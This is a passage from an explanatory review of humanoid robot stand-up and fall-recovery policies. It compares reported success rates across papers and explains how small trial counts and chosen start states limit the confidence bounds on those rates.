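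Huang, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Humanoid Standing-up Control across Diverse Postures*, added start states beyond flat ground by designing four simulated terrains that produce postures a robot is likely to meet in use. The success rates were 99.5% on the ground, 99.8% on a platform, 94.2% against a wall and 98.5% on a slope. An upward force helped lift the robot early in training and faded as the robot learned to stay up. The training also used separate value estimates for different groups of rewards, such as reaching the right height and moving smoothly. With a single value estimate, the robot never succeeded on any terrain.

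A robot that can get up from many postures may still be stuck if it falls under a table, because raising its body only presses it against the tabletop. *ROOF* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trained a policy to make room first, either by moving out from underneath or by pushing the obstacle away. It added a reward for reducing the overlap between the robot and the obstacle, without specifying a direction. Under simulated plates that could only move up and down, this reward raised the success rate from 18.9% to 88.5%. Under loose plates, the policy succeeded 98.6% of the time.

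Training started much like a reverse curriculum. In the first stage, 80% of episodes began with the robot partly upright or nearly standing. This share fell to 60% in the second stage, and every episode with an obstacle began with the robot lying low. On a physical G1, Lu and colleagues recorded 95 successes in 150 attempts (63%) across seven scenes, some with furniture that hadn't appeared in training. The policy receives no camera images, so the robot can detect what is above it only through contact.

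Recent systems also combine walking and getting up in one policy. *ReLoco* (2026) reports 20 trials in which people disturbed a physical robot while it walked or ran, and it continued or resumed its movement every time. With no failures in 20 trials, the success rate is above 86% with 95% confidence. But the robot fell to the ground in only four of these trials, so the same calculation gives a lower bound of 47% for recovery after a full fall. The 20 trials also exclude those in which the hardware's protection system activated.

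### Choosing ρ when nobody knows it

The success rates for getting up aren't directly comparable, because each team chose its own start states. Huang and colleagues chose the surfaces, He and colleagues dropped their robots, and Lu and colleagues took most of their start states from recordings of people getting up. *Test-Time Motion Steering for Perceptive Humanoid Fall Recovery* (2026) compares its method with two earlier ones from the same 46 starting configurations, with 20 trials for each. One of the earlier methods, FIRM, rarely completed a stable recovery in these tests, although its developers designed it to soften falls and get up afterwards. The developers of a competing method chose these configurations, so the result doesn't settle which method is best in general.

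Nobody knows in advance how often a household robot will fall on its back, on its front or under a table, but the designer may be able to list the main kinds of start state and test the policy on each separately. If the policy succeeds at least 90% of the time from every kind, it also does so from any mixture of them, because an average can't be lower than the lowest value in it. In He and colleagues' simulation, the policies trained on varied poses succeed in at least 92.1% of episodes for any mixture of back and front poses, compared with 30.3% for those trained on one pose.

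This works only if the list is complete and the start states within each kind follow the tested distribution. A robot under a table may be lying in a familiar pose and still be unable to get up. The tester also needs enough trials of each kind. *Unified Perceptive Fall Safety for Humanoids* (2026) reports five trials per setting on a physical robot. Five successes in five trials would show with 95% confidence only that the success rate is above 55%. To have the same confidence for all ten kinds together, if there were ten, the tester would have to divide the 5% risk of error among them, which would lower the bound for each to 35%.

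A longer list is more likely to include the start states that matter, but it leaves fewer trials for each. Once the robot is in use, the designer can record where episodes start. These records show how common each kind of start state is, so the designer can replace the worst-case figure with a weighted average of the measured success rates. They may also reveal kinds that were missing from the list, which the designer can add to training and testing.
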